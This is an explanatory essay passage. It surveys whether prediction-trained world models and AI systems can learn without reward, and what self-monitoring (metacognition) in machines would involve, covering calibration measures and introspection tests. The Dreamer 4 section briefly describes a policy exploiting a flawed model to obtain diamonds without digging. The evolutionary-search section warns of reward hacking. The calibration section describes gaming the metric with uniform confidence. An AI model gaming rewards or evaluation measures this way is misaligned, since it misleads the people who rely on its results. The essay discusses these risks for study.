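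*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) tried another combination, training reward-based policies on LeWorldModel's frozen latent states. On Two-Room, the policy succeeded in 85% of trials, about as often as LeWorldModel's planner. On Reacher, a policy that could practise freely and received detailed rewards succeeded in only 4%. Random actions succeed more often in the table above, so the failure is probably due more to a bad training setup than to a limit of reinforcement learning.

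### What happens when the background changes colour?

All the world models so far trained and planned in scenes that looked much the same. Maes and colleagues also tested them on versions of Push-T with one visible change at a time. These are the success rates in percent:

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Background colour | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
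| Agent colour | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Block colour | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Agent size | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Agent shape | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Block shape | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

LeWorldModel solved 50.8% of these trials even with no change, so they were apparently harder than the standard ones. A new background colour cut the success rate to 6%, although the colour doesn't affect how the block moves. The encoder had learned to represent scenes with one colour scheme, and the predictor had learned only from those representations.

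Prediction error predicted these failures poorly. The researchers ran 256 trials in each of four settings, which ranged from familiar expert recordings to random movement with every visual feature changed. The error rose as the scenes became less familiar, but within each setting, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Average error doesn't measure whether a model ranks the available plans correctly, which is what a planner needs.

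The perturbation test did not include any reward-trained policies, so it can't show whether they are more robust than predictive systems. A policy that takes camera images could fail for the same reason.

One possible remedy is a sensor that doesn't record colour. Oberweger and colleagues trained a version of LeWorldModel on simulated laser scans, which contain only the positions of points on surfaces. It solved 87% of trials on Two-Room, 80% on Reacher, 84% on Push-T and 66% on Cube, close to their results with images. They didn't test it on altered scenes. Changing a block's shape would still alter the scans, though changing the background colour wouldn't.

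### Dreamer 4

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, put prediction and reward to work in separate stages. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learns to play the video game Minecraft from recordings:

1. A world model learns to predict video of the game. Only a small part of the video needs to include the player's actions.
2. The researchers add outputs that predict the recorded actions and rewards for a given task. This gives the agent a policy that imitates the recorded play and a model of the reward.
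3. The policy practises inside the world model. The reward model scores the imagined results, and reinforcement learning improves the policy while the network that predicts the game stays fixed.

The design prevents information about the task from affecting the predictions. Otherwise, the model might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find them, rather than when the player digs in the right place. A policy trained in such a model could find diamonds there without digging for them.

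In the third stage, the program makes actions more likely if they led to a better result than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one. It ignores the size of the difference, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate training. It also penalises the policy for moving far from the one learned by imitation, which helps keep it in situations the world model has learned to predict.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recordings, without practising in the game itself. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 also made substantially more progress than an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from 100 times as much data.

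Imitation must also have contributed a lot to this result. Dreamer 4 uses a discount factor of 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value, and one 20,000 steps away counts for practically nothing. The reward for the final diamond alone therefore could not have taught the policy how to begin.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an experiment with the previous version of Dreamer that helps to separate the contributions of prediction and reward. The experiment stopped either rewards and values or image reconstruction from shaping Dreamer's latent states, one at a time. Dreamer depended mostly on reconstruction, which has nothing to do with the task. Prediction therefore supplied most of the agent's knowledge of its surroundings, although the policy still learned from reward in both cases.

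### Language agents that learn from their own mistakes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, used prediction to train language model agents for tasks such as booking flights on a website. Many websites provide no reliable reward, since a form may appear to go through without any sign of whether each field was right. The usual alternative is to train the agent to copy expert demonstrations, but then it never sees what happens when it departs from them.

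Early experience fills this gap. At each step of an expert demonstration, the language model proposes actions other than the expert's, carries them out and records the results. It then trains to predict those results with the usual prediction loss. For instance, if the model enters an impossible date, it learns to predict the error message. It then learns to copy the experts. The same network makes the predictions and chooses the actions, so the method doesn't need a planner.

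The team also tested self-reflection, in which the model compares the results of its own action and the expert's, writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better, and trains on that explanation.

Both methods beat plain imitation across eight environments, including web browsing, household navigation, tool use and long-term planning. They also handled unfamiliar tasks better, and they matched or beat imitation while using half of the expert data or less. In environments with a reliable reward, agents were then trained with reinforcement learning, and those that began with early experience ended up substantially better than those that began with imitation.

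The benefit of prediction remained after reward training, which is good evidence that prediction and reward complement each other. But the expert demonstrations had already shown which actions were good, so the result isn't evidence that an agent can learn what to do from prediction alone.

The strongest language models in late 2026 are trained in a similar order on a far larger scale. Zhu describes them as first learning to predict the next token of internet text, then going through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Researchers have mostly tested reward-free world models on short tasks in simulation, with a few tests on robot arms, and LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters. The two kinds of system differ so much in size, data and tasks that the gap in their performance doesn't show how much reward contributes.

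### Can reward alone produce a world model?

A reward-trained agent may learn to predict its surroundings even if it isn't explicitly trained to. In 2019, Freeman, Metz and Ha tested this with a method called observational dropout. Their agent received the real observation on randomly chosen steps. On the others, it received the output of a second network, which took in the previous observation and the agent's action. The researchers kept only changes to the system that increased its reward, and never trained the second network to match the real observations.

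The second network still learned to fill the gaps with rough predictions, because an agent with misleading inputs earned less reward. In a task where a cart must swing a pole upright, the researchers could train a new policy entirely inside this network and then use it on the real task. The predictions were imperfect, but they preserved what mattered for earning reward.

In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a much more general result. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made up of as many as n stages, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who knows how the agent would act for every goal can work out the probability P of each change in its surroundings, with an error of at most

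√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. The agent must try the door 100 times and can choose between two goals: the door opens more than k times, or it opens at most k times. A capable agent picks "more" when k is 40 and "at most" when k is 90. Its choice switches when k is near 70, which reveals the probability that the door opens.

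The guarantee gets stronger as the agent becomes more general. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the maximum error is 0.79 for goals with two stages, which is too large to be useful, and 0.08 for goals with 101 stages. Agents that care only about the next step don't have to contain a world model.

The theorem applies however the agent was trained, so any agent that is general enough must learn much of the same knowledge from reward as from prediction. The policies that failed in Sobal and colleagues' new mazes were not general enough. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, assumptions that may not hold for a robot with a camera. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent plans with it or could report it.

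### Accurate predictions, wrong rules

Training on prediction does not guarantee a correct world model either. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained networks like those used in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always suggested a legal next turn and produced working routes. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by these routes, it contained many streets that don't exist. The networks also performed badly on routes with detours, because they had no reliable map.

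A network trained on random routes handled detours better than networks trained on efficient routes. Efficient routes skip most wrong turns, so they contain less information about how the streets connect. This result is consistent with Klindt and colleagues' advice to collect data with near-random movement.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in physics a year later. They trained a network until it accurately predicted the orbits of simulated planets, then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. Its force predictions implied an incorrect law of gravity, which changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits instead of the rule that produces them. Maes and colleagues cite other recent work in which models fitted trajectories well without recovering the laws behind them.

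A predictive model for a robot may lack a rule as basic as how contact works. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can generate a convincing video of a robot at work even though objects vanish or the gripper moves them without holding them properly.

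## What would count as self-monitoring in a machine?

A system that could detect its own faults, such as the imaginary streets in the taxi network's map, could ask for help before they caused trouble. Psychologists call this ability metacognition, which means monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to control them.

### Monitoring and control

This definition follows *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a study of how people manage their own memory. It divides cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring updates this model with information from the object level, while control lets the meta-level start, continue or stop an action at the object level. The paper compares monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking.

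For example, a student learning French words judges how well she knows each one (monitoring) and moves on once she expects to remember it (control). If she overestimates how well she knows a word, she stops too early. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, researchers told students to study each item until they were sure they would remember it. The students then recalled only 49% of the items.

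A system can also have monitoring or control without the other. Nelson and Narens mention a "spylike" mechanism, which has information about a system but can't affect it. A student who spends exactly five minutes studying every word, however well she knows it, has control without monitoring.

Self-monitoring in this sense does not require consciousness. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, explicitly exclude conscious introspection from their definition for AI systems. Some philosophers think a mental state becomes conscious when the mind monitors it in the right way. *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026) rejects this view and argues that a system could monitor itself perfectly without experiencing anything. Researchers don't need to settle this dispute to find out whether a robot detects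 its own mistakes.

### Five capacities

Debates about self-knowledge in machines often run together five capacities:

1. Registering surprise after an event
2. Estimating uncertainty beforehand
3. Knowing whether one's own answer is right
4. Modelling one's own behaviour
5. Detecting one's own internal states

A system can have any one of these and lack the next.

Researchers can test for surprise by showing a system an impossible event, such as a ball passing through a wall, and checking whether a signal the system itself calculates goes up. A world model passes if it compares each prediction with the next camera frame. But if it outputs only a single prediction, it can't indicate beforehand that a coin toss is harder to predict than a falling ball.

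The test for uncertainty compares the probabilities a system gives before events with what happens. For example, a language model with a table of its past accuracy on each type of question might accurately report a 99% chance of success before adding two three-digit numbers and an 80% chance before multiplying them. But it would report 80% for every multiplication, including the 20% it gets wrong, so these estimates can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

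Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tests for this by asking a language model after each answer whether it wants to keep or withdraw it. The score is

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

A model that withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones scores 40 percentage points, the difference between the two rates. A model that withdraws all of its answers, or none, scores 0. A program that multiplies with an unreliable network and then checks each product by exact division would score 100. But that program doesn't model its own tendencies, so it couldn't predict which digits it will get wrong later.

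*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Binder and colleagues of whether a model knows its own behaviour. They trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does, it seems to have information that isn't in the records. However, a program could pass by running a copy of itself on the hypothetical question and reporting what the copy did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that a model that simulates itself this way need not represent its own internal states.

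Detecting internal states is the hardest of the five to test. Lindsey (2026) tests it with concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He records a model's activations (the numbers the network computes) while it reads text in capital letters, and subtracts its activations on a comparison text. He then adds the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought.

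Lindsey requires the model's report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state, and to be something the model could not have inferred from its own earlier output. The report must also come from a representation of the state rather than directly from the state. A model could fail this last requirement if researchers stimulate it so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that word is now the most likely.

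Singh and colleagues argue that even a correct yes-or-no answer isn't enough, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get unusually large. They therefore add trials in which an unusual prompt pushes the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. A detector of anything unusual would report an alteration in both cases, but a system that monitors its own states should tell them apart. They also say that even passing this test wouldn't prove introspection without evidence about the mechanism inside the model.

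### Does the system act on what it monitors?

A system could have all five capacities and still not change its behavior when it detects a problem. Control therefore needs a separate test of whether the system seeks help, replans or declines to answer because of what it monitored.

One of Cacioli's tasks gives the model three options before each question. It can answer directly, which earns full credit if it is right and none if it is wrong. It can also ask for a hint, which limits it to half credit, or decline, which earns a quarter. If a hint always leads to the right answer, the model should answer directly only when its chance of being right is above 50%, and ask for a hint otherwise. A model that always answers directly may have accurate confidence, but it doesn't use that confidence to choose among the options.

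LeWorldModel's planner makes a new plan after every few actions, however accurate its last prediction was, so replanning isn't always a sign of self-monitoring. Gao and Xu's planner comes closer because it uses an estimate of uncertainty to choose what to do, penalising plans for which two of its own predictions disagree.

It can also be hard to show that the monitoring caused the action. *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025) describes this problem in animal research. A monkey that skips hard trials may be judging its own memory, or it may have learned to avoid the images that tend to bring a penalty. Later experiments separated the main task more carefully from the decision to skip it. Similarly, a language model that asks for help with long questions may be responding only to their length. A more direct test would change the model's internal confidence signal without changing the question, and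 see whether the model then asks for help.

This kind of control doesn't require language. Proust cites a study in which 20-month-old children selectively turned to a caregiver for help when they couldn't remember where a toy was.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers measure the quality of a system's confidence in two main ways. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. To measure calibration error, they group the answers by stated confidence and average the gaps:

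Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. Discrimination, which psychologists also call sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes a common measure of it, the AUC. To calculate it, researchers pair every right answer with every wrong one and find the fraction of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

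Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and get seven right. The first assigns 70% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 90% confidence to its seven right answers and 60% to its three wrong ones.

| Measure | Always 70% | 90% if right, 60% if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.115 |

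The first system is perfectly calibrated, because its 70% answers are right 70% of the time. But all 21 pairs of right and wrong answers are tied in confidence, so its confidence doesn't distinguish errors from successes. The second system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it is badly calibrated. Its 90% answers are always right and its 60% answers are always wrong, which gives a calibration error of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and separation, and favours the second system.

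The second system is also more useful. Someone with time to check only three answers would pick the three with 60% confidence and find every mistake. With the first system, they would have to choose at random and find 0.9 mistakes on average. If the pattern holds on new questions, an engineer can also fix the second system's calibration by relabelling 90% as 100% and 60% as 0%. Relabelling can't help the first system, because all its answers have the same label.

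*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes giving every answer the same confidence as a way to "cheat" calibration. In small samples, this can even score better than honestly reporting the true probability that each answer is right. Suppose a system honestly reports a different probability for each of ten answers. Grouping the answers by confidence level puts one answer in each group, so each group's measured accuracy is either 0% or 100%. An answer with a true probability of 80% then has a gap of 0.2 if it is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, or 0.32 on average. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds that always predicting the average gets a lower error than honest prediction on the other calibration measures it considers.

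The AUC, a discrimination score, has a different weakness. It mixes skill at the task with skill at judging one's answers, as Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Psychologists separate the two by measuring task skill as d′ and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as meta-d′, on the same scale. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1 if confidence captures all the information behind the answers. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the ratio is 0.5, so the system has lost information that it could have used to judge its answers. These measures usually need fixed answer formats, such as multiple choice, so they are hard to apply to essays or conversations.

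### Where the 2026 taxonomies disagree

Several groups tried to define machine metacognition in 2026, and they disagree about what it includes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides it into monitoring, control and knowledge of one's own abilities. The framework covers only what a system can do, not how it does it. By its definition, well-calibrated confidence counts as monitoring even if the system never uses it.

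Ji and colleagues count monitoring as metacognitive only if the system can use the result for later evaluation or control. Their account also includes evaluation, or working out what a signal means, and adaptation, or using what was learned in later behaviour. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) requires a separate layer that both monitors and regulates an agent's normal loop. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) uses a much broader definition, which includes subjective feelings that accompany thinking, beliefs about knowledge, and collaboration with people and AI systems.

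Requiring a separate monitor may be too strict even for brains. Neuroscientist Ariel Zylberberg suggests in *Is confidence a second thought—or part of the first one?* (The Transmitter, 2026) that neural circuits may sometimes calculate confidence at the same time as the choice. It would be odd to disqualify a machine for doing the same. But how a system produces its confidence still matters when conditions change. The language model with a table of past accuracy would report 80% confidence for multiplications even if they became much harder.

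### A thermostat, a JEPA and a language model

A thermostat compares the room with a target temperature and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. This feedback loop monitors the room, not the thermostat. If the sensor sticks at 15°C, the heating stays on all night. Proust reports a similar objection, that broad definitions of metacognition might include keeping one's balance. One reply is that metacognition assesses the quality of information processing, such as remembering or categorising. A thermostat that shuts down when its two sensors disagree comes closer, because it checks its own measurements and acts on the result.

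While a JEPA such as LeWorldModel learns, a separate program calculates its prediction error, and the network never receives that error as an input. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the training program does the monitoring and control, and the network is the object level. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a system with a similar division, in which a controller monitors and corrects another model's training. After training, LeWorldModel's planner doesn't need to calculate the error. So the JEPA alone doesn't register surprise, even though researchers can calculate how surprising each frame was.

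An engineer could change this with a few lines of code that compare each prediction with the next frame and stop the robot if the error is large. The JEPA would be the same, but the robot would now monitor its predictions and act on the result. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, so they would credit the robot with this monitoring. Someone who wants to know what the network learned from prediction should test it without the added code.

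A language model that says it is unsure may only be repeating a phrase common in its training data. Nelson and Narens had a similar problem with human volunteers, and treated people's reports about their own minds as behaviour to explain rather than as accurate descriptions. Researchers can treat a model's reports the same way by checking whether it says it is unsure more often when it is wrong, and whether changing its internal confidence changes what it says. They also need to check what the model does next. If it says it is unsure about the dose of a medicine but recommends the dose anyway, the user has to decide how to handle the uncertainty.

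## Could learning to predict be enough to produce self-monitoring?

A prediction loss has no term for how well a model judges itself, so if a predictor learns to monitor itself, it must be because monitoring helps it predict. There are several arguments that monitoring would help, but each has a serious objection. The main alternative is that engineers, or a process like evolution, have to build monitoring in.

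### Learning accurate probabilities

A predictor that outputs probabilities gets the lowest average loss when they match how often outcomes happen. Suppose a ball rolls left 70% of the time. With the −log p loss, the average is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives "left" a probability of 70%. It rises to 0.69 if the model gives 50% and 0.76 if it gives 90%.

A model can also learn how large its errors usually are. It outputs a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

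L = log σ + (x − μ)² / 2σ²

where x is the true value. If the model is typically off by 2 units, so that its average squared error is 4, the average loss is 2.0 with σ = 1, 1.19 with σ = 2 and 1.51 with σ = 4. Training therefore pushes σ towards the real size of the errors, which looks like a first step towards self-monitoring.

In *Awareness of being*, Idei, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026) trained a simulated agent with a loss that contains a term of this kind. The agent moved around a square looking for food, and its senses became noisier when its energy was too low or too high. Part of its network learned to predict this noise from the agent's own condition and surroundings, so the agent could expect its senses to be less reliable when it was hungry.

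LeWorldModel can't learn this, because the squared distance it minimises doesn't contain σ. The problem is specific to this design, and VJEPA avoids it by predicting probabilities.

The more general objection is that calibration is different from self-monitoring. The 70% probability describes the ball, not the model, and it wouldn't show that someone had swapped the ball for a weighted one.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* cites experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex made people worse at judging their own performance, but no worse at the task itself, which was telling stimuli apart. This suggests that a system could get better at predicting without getting better at spotting its own errors.

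Defenders of learning by prediction can reply that judging oneself may be a form of prediction. *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* describes the view that children can evaluate their memory by starting a task and predicting how it will go, without forming a belief about what they remember. In one study it cites, children aged three and a half gave similar confidence ratings whether or not they had remembered an item. But they looked longer at the high-confidence rating when they had remembered it, so they had some information about their memory that their ratings didn't show.

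The psychologist Josef Perner objects that being uncertain is different from knowing that one is uncertain. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* pairs his objection with a similar one from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that an animal may react to anxiety on a hard trial without being aware that it lacks knowledge. Likewise, a network trained to predict is in an uncertain state when it gives 50% to each of two outcomes. This counts as monitoring and control only if another part of the system reads those probabilities and uses them, and the prediction loss doesn't train any part to do so.

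### When a system's own actions are in its data

A robot's recordings include its own actions, so a model that learns from them might seem to need a model of the robot. Whether it does depends on what the model has to predict. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three cases:

- An environment model takes the future actions as given and predicts the observations.
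- An agent model takes the future observations as given and predicts the actions.
- A joint model predicts both, as they will occur when this agent acts in this environment.

In this framework, two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. A detail that matters for one kind of model may therefore be irrelevant to another.

Their example is an environment with a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1. One action resets the bit at random and the other leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. Suppose the readings are right 80% of the time. After a reset and a reading of 1, the bit has an 80% probability of being 1. If the agent then leaves the bit unchanged and reads 1 again, the probability rises to 94%, and if the same happens once more, it rises to 98%.

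An environment model has to allow for any number of holds, each of which can lead to a new probability, so it needs infinitely many states. But the agent in this example is a simple controller that holds the bit once or twice after each reset. Its three memory states are enough to predict its future actions from its observations. A joint model needs only five states, because long runs of holds never happen.

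LeWorldModel is an environment model because it receives the actions as inputs. It can predict where a robot arm will end up if it moves left without being able to predict whether the planner will choose left. This is true even if all its recordings come from the same robot. An accurate world model therefore doesn't need a self-model.

A model that predicts its own outputs has to represent whatever determines them. Base language models learn to predict text written mostly by people, so they learn to model many authors rather than themselves. Further training on text that the model generated would encourage it to learn about its own behaviour.

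However, a model of behaviour can lack the information that self-monitoring requires. The controller's three memory states can be used to predict when it will reset the bit, but they don't record how certain it should be about the bit's value, so someone who knew only those states couldn't tell whether a guess about the bit was likely to be wrong.

Another problem is that a system learning only from its own habits gets no data about actions it never takes. The controller never resets the bit twice in a row, so a joint model has no information about what a second reset would do. Baltieri and colleagues prove that a joint model determines an environment model restricted to actions the agent might take, and that this restricted model can return only a failure symbol for any other action. But judging whether a choice was a mistake often requires knowing what a different choice would have led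 to.

Researchers can use the framework to decide what to look for inside a trained network, but it isn't evidence that any network has a self-model. Baltieri and colleagues leave the analysis of trained networks to future work.

### Predicting people who are predicting the system

Some people argue that any intelligent system that deals with others will need a model of itself, if only to understand how they see it. Suppose a robot and a person meet in a narrow corridor. The person steps to whichever side she expects the robot to leave free. To predict her, the robot has to predict what she expects it to do, and she may be trying to predict what the robot expects of her. Economists call these chains of expectations recursive belief hierarchies.

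This idea also suggests a way to define actions and goals without a reward. An action would be a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system holds it. If a robot's motors carry out whatever it predicts its arm will do, then the prediction "my arm will rise" is an action. A goal would be a predicted outcome that depends on the system's actions, such as "the cup will be on the shelf". "It will be dark tonight" isn't a goal, because that will happen whatever the robot does.

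Publishing a 99% chance that a bank will fail comes close to an action under this definition, because the announcement makes the failure likely. But a predictor could learn that high estimates tend to come true without representing itself as the cause. The definition excludes such cases because it applies only to predictors that already have beliefs about their own beliefs. It therefore describes how a self-modelling predictor could act, but can't show that learning to predict would produce one.

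A bigger problem for the argument is that the pressure to model oneself may not come from prediction. Most of the people in a base model's training text were not reacting to that model. Supporters of the argument attribute much of the pressure to post-training, in which engineers train a language model to be a helpful assistant that satisfies people's preferences. The model then benefits from representing what its users expect of it. But post-training often uses rewards, so a self-model that first appears then would be weak evidence that prediction is enough.

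To predict the person in the corridor, the robot needs a self-model only of how it looks from outside. It doesn't have to represent its prediction errors, because she can't see them. This self-model could be accurate even if the robot couldn't detect when its own judgement was unreliable.

Research on people gives some support to this distinction. In the brain-imaging experiments of *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty*, judging another participant's performance involved entirely different neural representations from judging one's own current performance. The two abilities may still share some brain regions, and one could have helped the other to develop. But a system that is good at predicting people isn't necessarily good at monitoring itself.

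### Estimating one's own precision

Active-inference theorists have a more direct argument, based on precision. Precision is the inverse of variance, and it determines how much weight a piece of evidence gets. Suppose a robot remembers a wall as being 10 metres away, with a variance of 4, and its sensor reads 6 metres, with a variance of 1. The precisions are 0.25 and 1, so the best estimate is

(0.25 × 10 + 1 × 6) / (0.25 + 1) = 6.8 metres

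If the robot works out that fog has raised the sensor's variance to 16, the estimate becomes 9.2 metres. A robot that estimates the precision of its own evidence is therefore monitoring that evidence and using the result. *Emotion Beyond Bias* similarly describes human confidence as an estimate of how accurate a judgement is likely to be.

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, argue that an AI system could gain access to its own "states of mind" in this way. Their model has three levels, the lowest of which interprets observations and chooses actions. The middle level treats the lowest level's conclusions as data and controls attention. The top level tracks where that attention is directed. They suggest adding a language model to describe what happens at these levels to users.

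Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, propose a "hyper-model" that controls precision at every layer of a system. They argue that if the layers also keep sharing their beliefs with each other, the world model comes to contain the knowledge that it exists. They distinguish this knowledge from self-consciousness.

One of the best replies comes from other active-inference theorists, including Friston. In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) argue that active inference is necessary for a change in what someone is conscious of, but don't claim that it is sufficient. Creatures without consciousness could behave according to the same principles. They write that a complete theory also has to specify the properties of the agent's model.

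Their point is about consciousness, but it applies to self-monitoring too. Active-inference agents learn and perceive by minimising free energy:

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E[log p(o|s)]

The first term measures how far the agent's beliefs about hidden states, q(s), have moved from its earlier beliefs, p(s). The second measures how well those beliefs explain the observations o. Neither term requires s to describe the agent, so an agent can minimise F with hidden states that describe only the weather.

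In the published models, designers usually add the self-monitoring themselves. Whyte and colleagues describe a simulated agent with one level that represents whether it is focused or distracted, and another that represents whether its "meta-awareness" is high or low. With low meta-awareness, the agent stayed distracted for longer and noticed its distraction only when it heard an unexpected sound. This shows what such a level could do, but not that training would produce it. Idei and colleagues included a number that sets how much their agent relies on its internal beliefs, and produced a simulated state of mindfulness by changing that number themselves.

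An agent's estimate of its own precision can also be very crude. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), this estimate is a single number, τ, which multiplies the precision of the agent's prior beliefs and of every cue. Halving τ in the wall example would double the variance of the robot's estimate of 6.8 metres without changing the estimate itself. The robot would become less confident, but it still couldn't tell whether its memory or its sensor was at fault.

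In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) plan a test that could count against their active-inference theory of consciousness. It uses an illusion in which a target disappears from people's awareness while it is still on the screen. In some trials, people move their eyes towards the target. In others, they keep their eyes still while the display moves to give them the same view. If the eye movements don't bring the target back into awareness sooner, that will be strong evidence against the theory. But even a positive result wouldn't show that a machine that estimates its own precision can detect its mistakes.

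### Building the monitor in

Dupoux and colleagues propose a separate component for monitoring, called System M. In their architecture, System A learns by observing and System B learns by acting, while System M controls when each of these two learns and what data each receives. Engineers make these decisions for today's AI systems.

System M doesn't process camera images or motor commands. It reads a small number of signals, which fall into three groups:

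- Epistemic signals describe how well Systems A and B are working. They include prediction error, confidence, novelty and how quickly the system is learning.
- Species-specific signals come from built-in detectors for important events, such as a direct gaze or an object rushing towards the system.
- Somatic signals come from the body, such as pain or a low energy level.

System M responds by connecting and disconnecting the other parts. It can turn learning on or off, set targets or internal rewards, and send Systems A and B data from memory instead of the senses. During sleep, for instance, it would shut off the senses and motors while the system learned from replayed memories. It could also let the system practise inside its own world model, as Dreamer does.

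For a robot that clears tables, System M's rules might be to act when prediction error is low, explore when it is high but falling, ask for help when it stays high, and recharge when the battery is low. System M does some of what LeCun's configurator does, but Dupoux and colleagues want its core rules to be hardwired so that they don't change during the system's life.

There is a practical reason to build in so much. System A needs good data, which System B has to collect. System B needs System A's representations to act sensibly, and System M needs reliable error signals from both. If all three started from nothing, none of them could begin to work. Animals avoid this problem because they inherit a partly organised brain, including some very simple detectors. An infant prefers faces, for example, because it prefers a dark T shape on a white background.

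Dupoux and colleagues admit that fixed rules may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school. They answer that the rules can stay the same while what they control changes. For example, a fixed rule could make a child pay attention to a teacher, and Systems A and B could then learn whatever the teacher explains.

They offer System M only as a blueprint, but a much simpler version of the idea already works. *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* describes a predictive network with a rule based on its average recent error. When the error is low, the rule tends to make the network rely more on its internal beliefs, which the researchers compare to mind-wandering. When the error is high, the rule tends to shift the network back towards sensory input. The network learned to predict patterns, but the researchers supplied the rule.

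A built-in monitor depends on the quality of its signals. When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery, prediction errors rose but the disagreement between predictors fell. A System M that relied on disagreement would have treated the slippery floor as safer than the normal one. A fixed table of rules also isn't a meta-level in Nelson and Narens's sense, because it could make a robot ask for help when its errors stay high but wouldn't represent which tasks the robot is bad at.

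### Does an outer search bring the reward back?

Nobody knows which rules System M should have. Dupoux and colleagues propose finding them with a search that resembles evolution:

1. The program chooses a set of numbers, φ, which plays the role of genes.
2. These numbers determine the starting state of Systems A and B and all of System M.
3. The system goes through a simulated life, in which Systems A and B learn under System M's control.
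4. A fitness function gives that whole life a score.
5. The program adjusts φ to improve the score, and the process starts again.

People would write only the fitness function and the simulated environments. The search would find the rest, including the rules for monitoring.

The fitness function is a reward in most important respects, because it scores behaviour and the search is designed to raise that score. Dupoux and colleagues themselves use the phrase "fitness rewards". Someone still has to decide what counts as a good life for a household robot, so ambiguous tasks are still hard to score.

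The risk of reward hacking also returns. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but their everyday behaviour often follows other signals, such as the urge to explore or play, and those signals can lead to addiction or self-harm. Dupoux and colleagues warn that artificial agents with similar internal signals could develop similar problems.

Unlike an ordinary reward, this one shapes what the system starts with, and System A can still learn from prediction alone during each life. But the architecture already involved rewards, because System B typically learns from them during its life.

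The search would also need an enormous amount of computation, because a whole life produces only one score. With a million lives of a million observations each, the program would process a trillion observations to get a million scores. Dupoux and colleagues expect fully autonomous learning systems to be decades away.

Engineers could avoid writing a separate reward by using prediction accuracy as the fitness function. But the search would favour systems that stay where everything is easy to predict, like the agent in the dark room. Testing every system on the same varied set of situations would prevent this, although people would have to choose the situations. Engineers could also skip the search and write System M's rules by hand. That would remove the outer reward, but the monitoring would come from the engineers and not from learning to predict.

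### What evidence would decide the question?

These results would help to separate the explanations:

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Learning accurate probabilities leads to self-monitoring | As a model trained only on prediction improves, it also gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even on equally hard questions | Its predictions improve, but its ability to spot its own errors doesn't |
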